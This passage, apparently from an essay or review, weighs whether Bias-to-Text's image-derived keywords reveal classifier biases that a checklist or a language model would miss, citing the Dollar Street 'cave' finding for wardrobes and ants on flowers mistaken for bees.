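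Even where the guesses are good, the developer can get them with less work by asking a language model for a checklist or by reading the papers. A generator that works from images has to add something to that list. Some of Kim and colleagues' results on larger datasets probably do. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different income levels, Bias-to-Text returned "cave" for misclassified wardrobes, because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms. A checklist would be unlikely to include that word. Bias-to-Text also found that a classifier mistook ants on flowers for bees, but a language model could probably guess that from the two class names.
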